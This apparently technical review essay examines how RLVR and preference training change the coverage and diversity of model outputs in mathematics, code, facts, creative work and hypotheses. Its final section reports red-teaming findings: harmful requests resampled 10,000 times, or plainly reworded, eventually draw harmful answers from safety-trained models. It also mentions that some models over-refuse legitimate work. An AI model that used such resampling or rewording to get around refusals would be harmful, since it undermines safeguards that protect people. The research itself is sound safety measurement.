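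To remove these issues, Chen Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, allowed 32,000 tokens, and drew 128 samples per problem. In the table, a problem is lost if the starting model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. The numbers of problems gained are calculated from the published losses and changes in coverage.

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Problems lost | Problems gained |
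|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason, 7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | 22 | 21 |

Both small models passed the crossover test, and neither large model did. ProRL is notable because its developers had reported that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve. The models also differ in training data and method, so the table can't show that larger models are safer from losses. It does show that the total can stay nearly the same while results on dozens of individual problems change.

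Yang also ran a controlled experiment from a single base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Yang trained four versions with GRPO, using different group sizes or KL penalties, and a fifth with SFT on reference solutions, then tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 samples for each of the 700 hardest. The GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 samples. At 4,096, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the SFT version solved 24 more. However, the crossover passed the strict test for only one of the four GRPO versions, and none of their deficits at 4,096 samples was statistically distinguishable from zero.

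A deficit of 17 in 3,000 is about half a percentage point, but GRPO reduced variety much more. Over 256 attempts at a problem, the base model gave about 18 different final answers on average, the GRPO versions about 4 and the SFT version 8.6. Most of the answers that disappeared must have been wrong, since a problem normally has one correct final answer. The SFT version also had an advantage in coverage unrelated to the optimiser, because it could learn methods the base model lacked from its reference solutions.

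### How training loses a correct answer

The ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective makes every correct answer more likely, so the losses must come from how training works in practice. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, proposes a simple account based on two modes, one correct and one wrong. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $w$ and training samples a group of $G$ answers. The chance that the group contains no correct answer is $(1-w)^G$. At $w = 1\%$ and $G = 8$, 92% of groups contain no correct answer, and GRPO learns nothing from them.

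Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same parameters and makes the model more confident in general. If this lowers $w$ before a correct answer turns up, the next group is even less likely to contain one. In Zhou's idealised version, the model eventually settles on the correct mode if $w$ started above some cut-off $c$, and on the wrong mode otherwise. The change in pass@k for that problem is then

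$$\Delta_k = \begin{cases} (1-w)^k & \text{if } w \ge c \\ -\left[1-(1-w)^k\right] & \text{if } w < c \end{cases}$$

If training raises the success rate per attempt on a problem from 30% to 100%, pass@1 on that problem rises by 70 points, but pass@256 rises by almost nothing because 256 attempts would have solved it anyway. If training lowers the rate from 1% to zero, pass@1 falls by only 1 point, but pass@256 falls by 92. A benchmark with both kinds of problem will therefore show a crossover, with the trained model ahead at pass@1 and behind at pass@256. A developer who watches only pass@1 will hardly notice the loss.

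Zhou's experiment provides only weak support for this account. Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 problems at the edge of the base model's reach, but only 201 problems of all kinds, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The GRPO scores also match those of Yue and colleagues to within 0.3 points on both benchmarks, although Zhou describes three new training runs.

Chen Yang's results provide a better test, and they contradict the idea of a single cut-off. Training made hard problems easier on average, but not all of them. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Chance can't explain the drop to zero, because if the success rate were unchanged, the probability of 128 straight failures would be less than one in a million.

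Chance explains more of the apparent losses among the rarest solutions. The starting model solved 27 of the competition problems exactly once in 128 attempts. ProRL never solved 44% of these, and DeepScaleR never solved 59%. But a problem with an unchanged success rate of 1 in 128 would go unsolved in 128 attempts 37% of the time, so many of these losses may be due to chance.

Training may affect two equally hard problems differently, depending on how the wrong answers are distributed. Yang derives this from a version of the training objective that also sharpens the distribution, raising each probability to a power greater than 1. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 10%, the power is 2, and we ignore the reward. If a single mistake has the other 90%, the weights become $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and the correct answer's probability falls to 1.2%. If the 90% is spread evenly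 over 90 mistakes, their weights add up to only 0.009, and the correct answer's probability rises to 53%.

Preference training could also suppress rare correct solutions. A bias towards familiar text raises the model's original probabilities to a power greater than 1, so it would suppress a rare correct solution most strongly when the model has one popular alternative. In open-ended work, this could happen even if the alternative isn't wrong, as long as it is more familiar.

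The lost problems in Yang's data partly fit this explanation. On them, DeepScaleR and ProRL gave the same wrong answer in 51% to 58% of attempts, compared with 32% on equally hard problems that they still solved. In about half the cases, this was also the starting model's most common wrong answer. Over 99% of the attempts ended normally with a final answer, so the token limit did not cause these failures.

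Some of these solutions had become too rare to find in practice. In a separate test with a limit of 16,000 tokens, ProRL seemed to have lost the ability to solve 22 problems, and 13 of them remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each. Their success rates are therefore probably below 1 in 1,400. For nine such problems, Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution written by the starting model. The first 128 tokens never helped. The first 2,048 led to a correct answer 2% of the time, and the first 4,096 only 17% of the time.

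The trained model's reasoning on one olympiad problem shows how this can happen. The correct answer was 179/250, and the model found the key step, which was to notice that some of the regions it was adding up overlapped. It then questioned this, went back to its earlier calculation, and gave 89/125, the same answer it gave in 125 of its 128 attempts. The model could still produce the idea the solution needed, but it no longer relied on it.

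Greater accuracy doesn't seem to require this loss of coverage. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, substituting the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. The substitutions changed about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. Each attempt by the combination takes more computing, because both models run at every step. Still, the result suggests that a small part of what RLVR changes produces most of the gain in accuracy, and that some of the rest only reduces coverage.

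### Problems gained as well as lost

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) drew 1,024 samples per problem. After RLVR on mathematics, the number of AIME 2024 problems that Qwen3-14B solved at least once fell from 27 to 25 of 30. On AIME 2025 it rose from 23 to 25. The base model had solved one of the two lost problems three times and the other once. One of the two gained problems went from no correct answers to 24, and the other from none to one. With so few successes, a second set of samples could easily give different totals, and Cheng and colleagues calculate that neither change is statistically significant.

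The programming results cover more problems and include some much larger changes. On 377 problems from CodeContests, a set of programming competition tasks, training on mathematics and code together raised pass@1 from 19.7% to 31.6%. The model lost 22 problems and gained 12. If losses and gains were equally likely, an imbalance this large would occur about 12% of the time. But one loss was certainly real, although the lost solution had not been rare. The base model had solved that problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts by sorting the numbers first, and after training all 1,024 programs were too slow. On another problem, the trained model succeeded 74 times and the base model never did. Training the same base model on mathematics alone produced a small net gain on CodeContests, so the direction of the change depends on the training data.

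The largest expansions came on BoxNet, a puzzle about planning how to move boxes to their targets. RLVR on mathematics raised Qwen's coverage from 34 to 51 of 100 puzzles. Google's Gemma 3, which had already been trained as an assistant, went from 16 to 30, although its average accuracy fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. This reverses the usual crossover, since Gemma solved more of the puzzles but succeeded less often overall. On one puzzle, the number of successes in 1,024 attempts rose from 0 to 749. That change is hard to reconcile with a general claim that RLVR only narrows what a model can do.

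Counting the problems a model solves at least once doesn't show whether unusual methods survive training, so Cheng and colleagues had a language model sort solutions by their main idea. Across 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. In one programming task, eight of the base model's 16 answers used an efficient search, six compared every pair of numbers, and two sorted the positions by value. After training, all 16 used the efficient search. Losing the slow comparison was probably an improvement, but losing the sorting method is closer to losing an unusual proof.

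In the same experiment, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to that question. Training may not have introduced these methods, because a second batch of base-model answers would also contain some that the first batch lacked. The study doesn't report a comparison with a second batch, so how often training introduces new methods is unknown.

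Shan Yang offers a way to estimate how much newly solved problems contribute to average accuracy. Let $U$ be the problems that the starting model answered wrongly in all eight attempts, and $U'$ those that the trained model answered wrongly in all eight. With $n$ problems in total, the net contribution, called reach, is

$$\text{reach} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{U} \text{trained pass@1} - \sum_{U'} \text{starting pass@1}\right)$$

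The rest of the gain comes from finishing more answers within the token limit or from getting a larger share of finished answers right, which Yang calls reliability. On the main physics set, with the token limits used in training, the 20 trained models gained an average of 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% held up after more sampling or a reading of the solutions.

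Eight attempts are too few to establish that the starting model couldn't solve a problem, so $U$ probably includes many problems with rare correct solutions. Because reach subtracts losses from gains, a small value could mean that little changed or that large changes cancelled out. The result does show that most of the improvement in headline accuracy comes from problems the model could already solve fairly often, so that improvement is a poor guide to what happens to rare correct solutions.

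Whether training expands coverage seems to depend on what the model can already do. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes the ability to carry out each step of a solution from the ability to produce a whole one. Reinforcement learning can make whole solutions common if the model already produces some, but it has nothing to reward if the model never combines the steps. In experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, some models performed every step reliably and still didn't improve. Reinforcement learning produced large gains after a modest number of worked examples had made complete solutions possible.

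### Rare facts that become the usual answer

The clearest case of training making unlikely correct answers more likely comes from factual questions. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three assistant models to answer without written reasoning. They rewarded correct answers and removed from the test any fact that also appeared in training. Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 30% to 46% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The models could not have learned the tested facts during this training, so the knowledge must already have been in the models.

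Before training, Yang and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question, then looked at the questions a model had got wrong with its single most likely answer. Training fixed about 52% of these questions when the correct answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in the draws, and between 6% and 13% when it had never appeared. One or two attempts after training were often as good as 16 or 32 before, but at 256 attempts the gap had mostly closed. Training had made answers that were already available more likely, but had added few that a user could not have found through repeated attempts.

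Rare correct answers were also surprisingly useful for training. Facts that had never appeared in 128 draws made up about 18% of the training set, and training on these alone produced about 83% of the full gain. Training on the other facts alone might also have produced most of the gain, so their contribution wasn't necessarily just 17%. Still, the result conflicts with the simplest version of Zhou's account, in which answers too rare to appear in a small group are lost. Over many rounds of sampling, some of these answers did turn up, and each appearance made the next one more likely.

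The method brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, whose questions the models almost never got right. DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, raised Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions by only 0.3 points. Unlike reinforcement learning, it can't reward a rare answer that is missing from those pairs. The comparison measured accuracy, not coverage, so it doesn't show whether DPO made any correct answers rarer.

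Facts are also an easier case than proofs, because a factual question usually has one correct answer, and training that concentrates on it loses nothing of value. A theorem can have many proofs, so training can raise the chance of proving it while dropping the most interesting ones. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) found the familiar crossover even in whether models proved a theorem at all. With one attempt per theorem, a GRPO model was far ahead of the SFT model it was trained from, but by 16 attempts the SFT model had overtaken it.

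### New proofs

Benchmark problems have known answers, but in 2026 AI systems also proved results that had defeated mathematicians for years. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

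In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The theorem means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the company's system, using a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

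These proofs refute the claim that post-training removes all unusual proofs. The companies have not disclosed how they trained the models, but a model that can pursue a research problem for days has almost certainly had extensive post-training. Moshkovitz's judgement is especially relevant because it concerns the idea behind the proof as well as its correctness. A search could still find a construction that specialists had missed, whatever post-training did to these models' output distributions.

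They don't show whether post-training made such proofs rarer or more common, because nobody has published the same search with the base model. A fair comparison would be hard to run because a base model may assign a reasonable probability to the key idea but be unable to plan, use tools and check its work for three days. Developers would first have to give it some of those abilities, which would itself be post-training.

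An extensive search can also hide a large drop in a model's chance of producing a proof in a single attempt. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model finds each one with a probability of 1 in 10. A single attempt at the whole proof has a 1 in 10 billion chance of success. If the system can check each step and keep the ones that work, it needs only about 100 tries in total. If post-training then halves the chance of finding each step, the whole proof becomes about 1,000 times rarer in a single attempt, but the step-by-step search still needs only about 200 tries. Real proofs are rarely so easy to check in pieces, but success after days of searching is weak evidence of how likely the model is to produce the proof in a single answer.

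The system in the same example can discard thousands of failures and keep the one success because a formal proof checker accepts any valid proof, however unconventional. A scientist with a thousand proposed hypotheses has no such filter and may never get to the best one. The proofs are therefore weak evidence about rare good outputs in fields where people have to judge quality.

Because the training recipes are undisclosed, it is impossible to tell whether preference training in particular helped or hurt. The models' mathematical ability may come mainly from reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with preference training affecting little more than how they talk to users. A novel proof is also not necessarily an improbable output for the model that wrote it. The construction was new to mathematicians, but after enough reasoning it may have been the model's most likely next step.

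## Creative work and scientific hypotheses judged by people or models

No program can check whether a story is moving or a hypothesis is worth testing, so research on creative work depends on ratings. Post-trained models' ideas and stories resemble one another more than people's do, yet GPT-4 produced most of the top-rated ideas in a comparison of 400 product ideas. Much of this research compares AI with people, so it can't show what preference training changed. The few studies that compare training stages mostly examine typical outputs rather than rare ones.

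### Why the best idea can matter more than the average

A company looking for a new product develops only a few of the ideas it collects and drops the rest at little cost. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2009) argue that such a company would rather have 20 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 21 good ones. A manufacturer would prefer 21 good units, because it has to sell or scrap everything it makes.

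The best idea in a pool tends to be better if the pool is larger, the average idea is better, or quality varies more, as in best-of-N sampling. But a company also has to recognise its best idea. In an experiment by Girotra and colleagues, groups of four spent 30 minutes generating ideas, either together throughout or alone at first. Groups whose members started alone produced about three times as many ideas, and better ones on average. But neither kind of group could reliably pick out its best ideas. The groups' rankings had a correlation below 0.2 with those of independent judges.

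Such weak selection changes the conclusion of the earlier example with two bell curves. The best of 1,000 draws from the wide curve averages 3.24, but people have to identify that draw to benefit from it. If they choose the draw with the highest rating, and ratings correlate with quality at 0.2, their choice averages about 0.2 × 3.24, or 0.65. A single random draw from the narrow curve averages 1. So people who can't tell excellent ideas from ordinary ones may be better off with the narrower model, even if training has removed the best ideas.

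### Product ideas: more at the top, less variety

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared ideas for products that college students might buy for $50 or less. Business students came up with 200 of the ideas in 2021, before chatbots were common. GPT-4 wrote the other 200, half of them after seeing six successful ideas from earlier classes. About 20 college-age consumers rated how likely they would be to buy each product, and a separate panel rated novelty. To measure similarity, the study compared numerical representations of the ideas' meaning and averaged the results over pairs of ideas from the same source.

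| | Students | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas in the top 40 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Similarity | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.428 |

GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top 10%. GPT-4's writing style doesn't seem to explain this, because purchase intent hardly changed when a model rewrote the students' ideas in that style.

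Among the 400 ideas, GPT-4's were much more alike in content than the students', but their quality varied about as much. This doesn't support the claim in *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) that the similarity of AI ideas limits how much their quality varies. The paper argues from this claim that similarity also limits the quality of the best ideas. But ten desk organisers can range from useless to excellent, so less varied content needn't make the best idea worse.

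The top 40 are only a rough guide to exceptional ideas, though. One idea in ten is not very rare, and some of GPT-4's 35 successes may be versions of the same idea. The ratings are also noisy. When different people rated a student's idea and its rewritten version, the average ratings correlated at only 0.53, so the idea one panel rated highest would probably lose about half its lead with another panel.

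The students explored more unusual ideas, but the further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the lower its purchase intent tended to be. Students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas above the median for both novelty and purchase intent.

Sampling more ideas from GPT-4o produced closer matches to students' ideas. As the pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the student's idea that was hardest to match, it fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. GPT-4o might not match that idea with any practical number of samples, but nobody showed that the idea was valuable or that a base model would have come closer to it.

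### Random choices and games

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions. Three come from the Tülu 3 recipe, taken after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning stage. The fourth is Meta's own Instruct model. Each model came in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

When West and Potts asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. By a standard measure, their answers were at least about ten times as far from an even distribution as the base models' answers. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing preference, as a bias towards familiar answers would.

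When asked for ten numbers in a row, the models used the range more evenly, but the post-trained models' sequences most often had no repeats, whereas truly random sequences most often have three. Terwiesch and colleagues found a similar difference in product ideas. GPT-4o scored 0.679 for diversity (1 minus average similarity) when it listed many ideas in one session and 0.452 when each idea came from a fresh session. Measured variety therefore depends on whether a model's previous answers are in its context.

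West and Potts then had the models play games that reward unpredictability. In rock paper scissors, the opponent could see the model's probabilities and always played the move that beat its most likely choice. In hide and seek, the opponent searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
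|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, final | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The effect of preference training can be separated from that of SFT in the Tülu models, because DPO started from the SFT model. SFT lowered the score by 4 to 6 points in rock paper scissors and 45 to 52 in hide and seek. DPO lowered it further in all four comparisons, by 10 to 13 points in the first game and 32 to 36 in the second. Both stages made the models more predictable, with DPO having the larger effect in rock paper scissors and SFT in hide and seek.

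No move in these games is inherently better than the others, so the results show how evenly a model chooses among equally good options but provide little evidence about rare valuable ones. An assistant that can run code could also use a random number generator to choose its moves. Poetry is a closer test because one poem can be much better than another.

### Four poetry contests

West and Potts held contests for four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. The 70-billion-parameter base model, the final Tülu model and Llama Instruct each entered five poems per topic. People compared pairs of poems and chose the more original one, the more pleasant one or the one they preferred, with 60 comparisons per contest. West and Potts then used a statistical ranking to pick a single winner for each contest.

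| Contests won | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu, final | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model won all four originality contests, which would happen about once in 81 tries if the models were equally original. One of its coffee poems has caffeine dancing through the poet's receptors and ends "wake up brain!" A Tülu poem on the same topic begins "Rich aroma fills the air". People didn't generally prefer the more original poems. Across the contests, preference had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

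Training a reward model on such preferences would push it to favour pleasant poems, with almost no pressure to favour original ones. These raters recognised originality when asked about it, so the preference data would lack that information only because it was collected without asking them.

In the preference column, the base model's poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15, so they were usually among the less popular ones. Yet one of them won a contest, which is close to the 1.3 wins out of four that a model with a third of the entries would average by chance. A model with a lower average and a wider spread would produce this result, with mostly weak poems and an occasional winner. The results hint at this pattern, which matters most for rare valuable outputs, but four contests are far too few to establish it.

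None of the studies in this section compares the top few per cent of ideas before and after preference training. The poetry contests come closest because they pick the best entry, but the best of five is not a rare output. The contests also compare a base model with models that went through several stages of training, so the loss of originality could come from SFT, preference training or both.

### Stories at successive training stages

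*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) measured how similar stories are in plot and theme. The study took prompts and popular short stories from a Reddit writing forum and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. Two annotators judged each of 100 sets of three stories, choosing which of two stories was closer to the third, and they agreed on 86% of the sets.

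When the first story came from a model, they chose another model's story over a human one 91% of the time. When it came from a person, they still chose the model's story over another person's 73% of the time, although this figure comes from 11 sets. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that the strongest models write something like an average story, which resembles many human stories even though those stories differ from one another.

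Automated judges then compared stories from all ten models, including versions of Olmo 3 taken after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The judges were less likely to match two stories by the SFT model than two by either later model. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 made the SFT model's stories noticeably less alike but had little effect on the later models' stories. This is evidence that preference training itself made the plots more uniform, though it comes from one small model family. The base model was too incoherent to include, so the experiment can't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

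Nik Khah and Bahreini found a different pattern in the predictability of individual stories. SFT made stories more predictable, and DPO slightly reversed this. They measured how surprising each token was to a base model from another family. For OLMo-2, stories were 9.2% less surprising after SFT than stories by the OLMo-2 base model, and 7.0% less after DPO. For Zephyr, the drops from its own base model were 24.9% and 24.0%.

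Both results can be right, since preference training could make a model return to the same plots without making the wording of any one story more predictable. The results also came from different models, so differences in training data could explain the contrast too. The measurements describe typical stories, not a model's best story in a thousand.

That story would be hard to find with automated judges. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, the model judge gave every AI story the same score on some of the 11 dimensions of creativity, even though the stories came from different models. Scores on those dimensions can't be used to rank the stories.

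### Hypotheses from twelve models

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, tested how much consulting several AI models widens the range of hypotheses scientists get. They gave 12 models from four companies the full text of 102 papers, 50 on AI for materials science and 52 in biology. Each model wrote ten new hypotheses extending each paper.

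| | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity within one model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Average similarity between companies' models | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Effective number of hypotheses, ten from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Effective number of hypotheses, one from each of ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The effective number comes from a measure called the Vendi score. It starts with a table of the similarities between every pair of the $n$ hypotheses, divides the entries by $n$, and computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the resulting matrix. The score is

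$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

A set of ten identical hypotheses scores 1, and a set of ten completely dissimilar hypotheses scores 10. By this measure, using ten models instead of one adds less than one effective hypothesis.

The low scores mostly follow from the average similarities. If every pair among ten hypotheses had a similarity of 0.72, the score would be 3.1, and at 0.64 it would be 3.8. Both are close to the published figures for materials science. The scores therefore have the same problem that Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Artificial Hivemind*. Ten hypotheses that extend the same paper will share its subject and vocabulary, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Ten hypotheses with different ideas would score only 5.3 if their average similarity were 0.5. Scoring a set of hypotheses that scientists wrote for the same papers would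 show how low 3.6 is.

The experiment did not include base models, so it cannot show whether preference training caused the convergence. Bisht and colleagues argue that preference training narrows the range of hypotheses, and they describe their result as consistent with this. But the models probably learned from much of the same scientific literature, and all of them had just been given the same paper, which could also explain the convergence. Base models given these papers might converge as much.

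Bisht and colleagues worry that laboratories looking for new battery electrolytes could consult several models and still get suggestions from the same familiar families of materials. This practical warning applies whatever causes the similarity. They add that agents that criticise and rank a model's ideas only reorder what it has already produced. That is true of ranking, but criticism can also prompt the model to try something else.

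### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared project proposals written by 49 researchers in natural language processing with proposals on the same topics written by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other experts, who didn't know which proposals were which, rated the AI proposals as more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 on average against 4.84 for the human ones, and slightly less feasible.

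The system had drawn on a much larger set of about 4,000 short ideas per topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct, so further sampling was producing mostly repeats. Nobody ran the same search with a base model, which might have repeated itself less but would have written more unusable ideas.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned AI or human ideas. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed. Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. On many measures the human ideas then scored higher, reversing the earlier ranking.

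Reviewers of a proposal can't see a method's results, as they can with a finished project, so the first ratings partly measured how promising the ideas sounded. The reversal is in the averages, so one of the AI proposals could still be outstanding. But it shows that a reward model trained on ratings of proposals could learn to favour ideas that turn out worse than expected when tried.

Ratings of novelty are weak evidence of value in the other studies too. Among the 400 product ideas, novelty had a correlation of −0.08 with purchase intent, too small to distinguish from zero. Novelty ratings alone therefore can't show how many valuable ideas a model loses in preference training. If its ideas were rated less novel after training, some of the lost ideas might have been valuable. If the ratings stayed high, the model could still have lost its best ideas and kept ones that merely sound new.

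Even the claim that an idea is new often goes unchecked. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research and found that only 38% reported any method for verifying novelty.

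## How far training removes rare harm, and what legitimate work it removes too

Safety training makes openly harmful answers rare, but someone who keeps asking can often still get one. When researchers put the same harmful requests to five safety-trained models 10,000 times each, every model eventually answered some of them harmfully. It is uncertain how much rarer these answers are than in the base models, and one kind of harm, confident factual errors, becomes more common after post-training. Some models also refuse a lot of legitimate work, while others refuse very little of it and still reliably refuse clearly dangerous requests.

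### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 openly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT safety test, unaltered, to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. They first used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and so gives one fixed answer. They then sampled 10,000 answers per request at a temperature of 1. Another language model scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

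| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B reflects thousands of attempts at each request, and is not the share of its replies that are harmful. Someone who asks once will nearly always get a harmless reply, but someone who wants the harmful answer and can ask thousands of times will usually get it. Tests with few samples can also rank models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until the number of samples per request reached about 1,000, and to more requests after that.

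If a model answers a request harmlessly 10,000 times, its true rate of harmful answers to that request could still be as high as 1 in 3,300, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would give about 300 harmful answers if users sent the request a million times.

These counts are very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B is reassuring because it implies that the judge's error rate on Olmo's answers wasn't much above 1 in 50,000, assuming it erred equally often on every request. It would have to err about seven times as often on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to produce the whole 74%. Cruder judges do much worse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) drew 100 answers to each of 50 requests. A judge that looked for refusal phrases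 found a successful jailbreak for every request, while manual inspection found one for about 42%.

### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million would still probably not appear. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They draw answers from a second model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the difference. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under the model being tested and $q(y)$ its probability under the second model, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The probability of a harmful answer is

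$$\sum_y p(y)\,h(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

where $y_1, \ldots, y_k$ are samples from the second model. Suppose there is only one harmful answer, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the tested model and 1 in 2 under the second. About 500 of 1,000 samples from the second model will be harmful. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a typical error of about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million answers to be as precise.

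The real reduction in samples is smaller because harmful answers have very different weights, and a few large weights can dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues matched ordinary sampling's results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The second model must also be able to produce every harmful answer that the tested model can. If it almost never produces some kind that the tested model does, the estimate will usually be too low. Ordinary sampling can't check the smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request, so these are best read as "extremely rare". In principle, the same formula works for any rare output that a judge can recognise, including a valuable one.

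Estimates that need less computation made it practical to test many wordings. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 plain rewordings of nearly every request, with no attempt to trick the tested models. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. That is an extreme case, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common enough that the rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another. We would expect such gaps if training lowers the probability of the harmful answers sampled during training and has weaker, uneven effects on other harmful answers.

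### What the base models would have answered

The figures from Angell and colleagues describe models after training, so they can't show how much harm training removed. That would require rates from the base models on the same 313 requests.

Base models often refuse harmful requests, though less often than trained models do. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three small base models and their chat versions, using greedy decoding. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average and the chat versions refused 90%, so the share not refused fell about fivefold, from 52% to 10%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests.

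Base models refuse harmful requests at very different rates. In the comments on the post, Kissane reported that Pythia, an older model trained on a public dataset, refused only 13% of them. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), a Qwen base model refused 97.5% of 200 direct harmful requests, a Llama base model refused 47.5%, and a Ministral base model refused 29.5%. All three refused more after post-training, but the Qwen model's rate could rise by at most 2.5 percentage points.

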